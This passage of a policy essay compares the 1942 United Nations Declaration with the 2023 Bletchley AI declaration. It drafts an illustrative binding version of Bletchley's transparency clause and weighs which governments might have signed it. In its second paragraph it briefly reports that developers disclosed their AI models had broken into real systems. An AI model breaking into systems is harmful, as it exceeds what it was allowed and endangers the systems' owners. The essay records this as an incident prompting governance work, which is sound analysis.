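The State Department produced such a text in 1943, the draft United Nations Protocol that Welles sent to Roosevelt. It would have expired once a permanent organisation existed. It included an Armaments Inspection Commission, most of whose members would come from countries without their own seat on the council. The commission would inspect the defeated enemies, and other countries only under later agreements. Governments never adopted the protocol, but its list of associated nations reappeared at Yalta, which suggests that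 a draft treaty can be useful even if governments use only part of it.

The political conditions may already be changing. The Chatham House paper came out in March 2026, before developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The incidents were alarming, but far less serious than the attack on Pearl Harbor.

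Other writers doubt that looking for the right precedent is useful. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of studies of existing institutions, advises readers to ask which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution it should imitate. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 international documents, recommends cooperation in specific fields before any comprehensive agreement on broad principles.

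The 1940s offer some support for this approach. Delegates worked out arrangements for food, relief and money before the San Francisco conference met in 1945, so practical cooperation did not have to wait for a full set of principles. But the short 1942 Declaration made that cooperation somewhat easier, because the relief agency built its membership around the governments that had signed it and added nations associated with them.

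### A sentence from Bletchley, redrafted

Redrafting the Bletchley sentence on transparency shows what would make a statement of principle more like the 1942 Declaration. In the original, the governments "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about how those actors intend to track and limit dangerous capabilities. The redraft below is an illustration that no government has proposed, written as if the governments had adopted it in November 2023.

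> 1. Each Government pledges itself to require every company training frontier AI models in its territory to give a named public body its plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities, and to report serious incidents to that body within 72 hours.
> 2. Each Government pledges itself to put this requirement into effect by 1 November 2024, and to publish a yearly account of how companies have met it.
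> 3. These pledges do not apply to models built solely for national defence.
> 4. Any other government that names such a body may adhere by notifying the Government of the United Kingdom.
> 5. Governments that have adhered by 1 November 2024 may take part in drafting any later agreement on frontier AI.

The words "pledges itself to require" replace encouragement with a duty to make rules. Most of the 28 countries at Bletchley could easily have accepted this duty, because they had no company training such models. Nine Central American and Caribbean republics were in a similar position in 1942, when they pledged their full resources to a war they were not actually fighting. The Biden administration could perhaps have signed too, since two days before the summit Biden had issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report to the government. But President Trump revoked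 the order in January 2025, so the United States might have been in breach less than three months after the pledge fell due.

The word "frontier" would need a firmer definition. The Bletchley text describes frontier models by comparison with "today's most advanced models", which lets a government argue that its own companies have not reached the frontier. The 1942 declaration avoided this problem by naming the Tripartite Pact, whose members everyone knew. A fixed threshold for computing power would solve the problem for a year or two, but it would also make it obvious that the duty fell mainly on American companies, which Washington might have resisted.

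Keeping the November 2024 deadline could have led the EU and the six member states that attended the summit not to sign. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act at the time, and the act's duties for makers of general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The EU and those states would probably have signed if the deadline had been moved to that month.

The yearly account is a weak check, since each government would be reporting on itself. Even so, China might have refused to publish one, and the United States might have objected if China's accounts were empty. If the text had also required outside inspectors with access to the models, China would almost certainly have refused to sign, and others probably would have too. The exemption for defence would make the text easier for military powers to sign, but it would leave out some of the most worrying systems. The word "solely" is meant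 to stop a government from exempting a commercial model because its army also uses it.

The last two clauses might have attracted more signatures. New Zealand wanted to join the Bletchley Declaration even without a clause inviting it to, and 11 governments hurried to sign the 1942 Declaration once signing promised them a seat at the San Francisco conference. The chance to help draft a later agreement might appeal most to smaller countries that fear having rules imposed on them. But governments that missed the deadline could reasonably complain of being shut out, and some signatories would dislike even a hint of a later agreement.

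The ten countries that endorsed the leaders' text at Seoul, along with the EU, are a reasonable guess at who might have accepted the whole redraft with a later date. That is about a third of the countries at Bletchley, and China is not among them. Britain could have kept more signatories by leaving the original declaration open to everyone and offering the redraft as a separate text for governments willing to go further. The firmer 1942 declaration attracted far more governments than the two that issued the Charter because most of its signatories were already at war.
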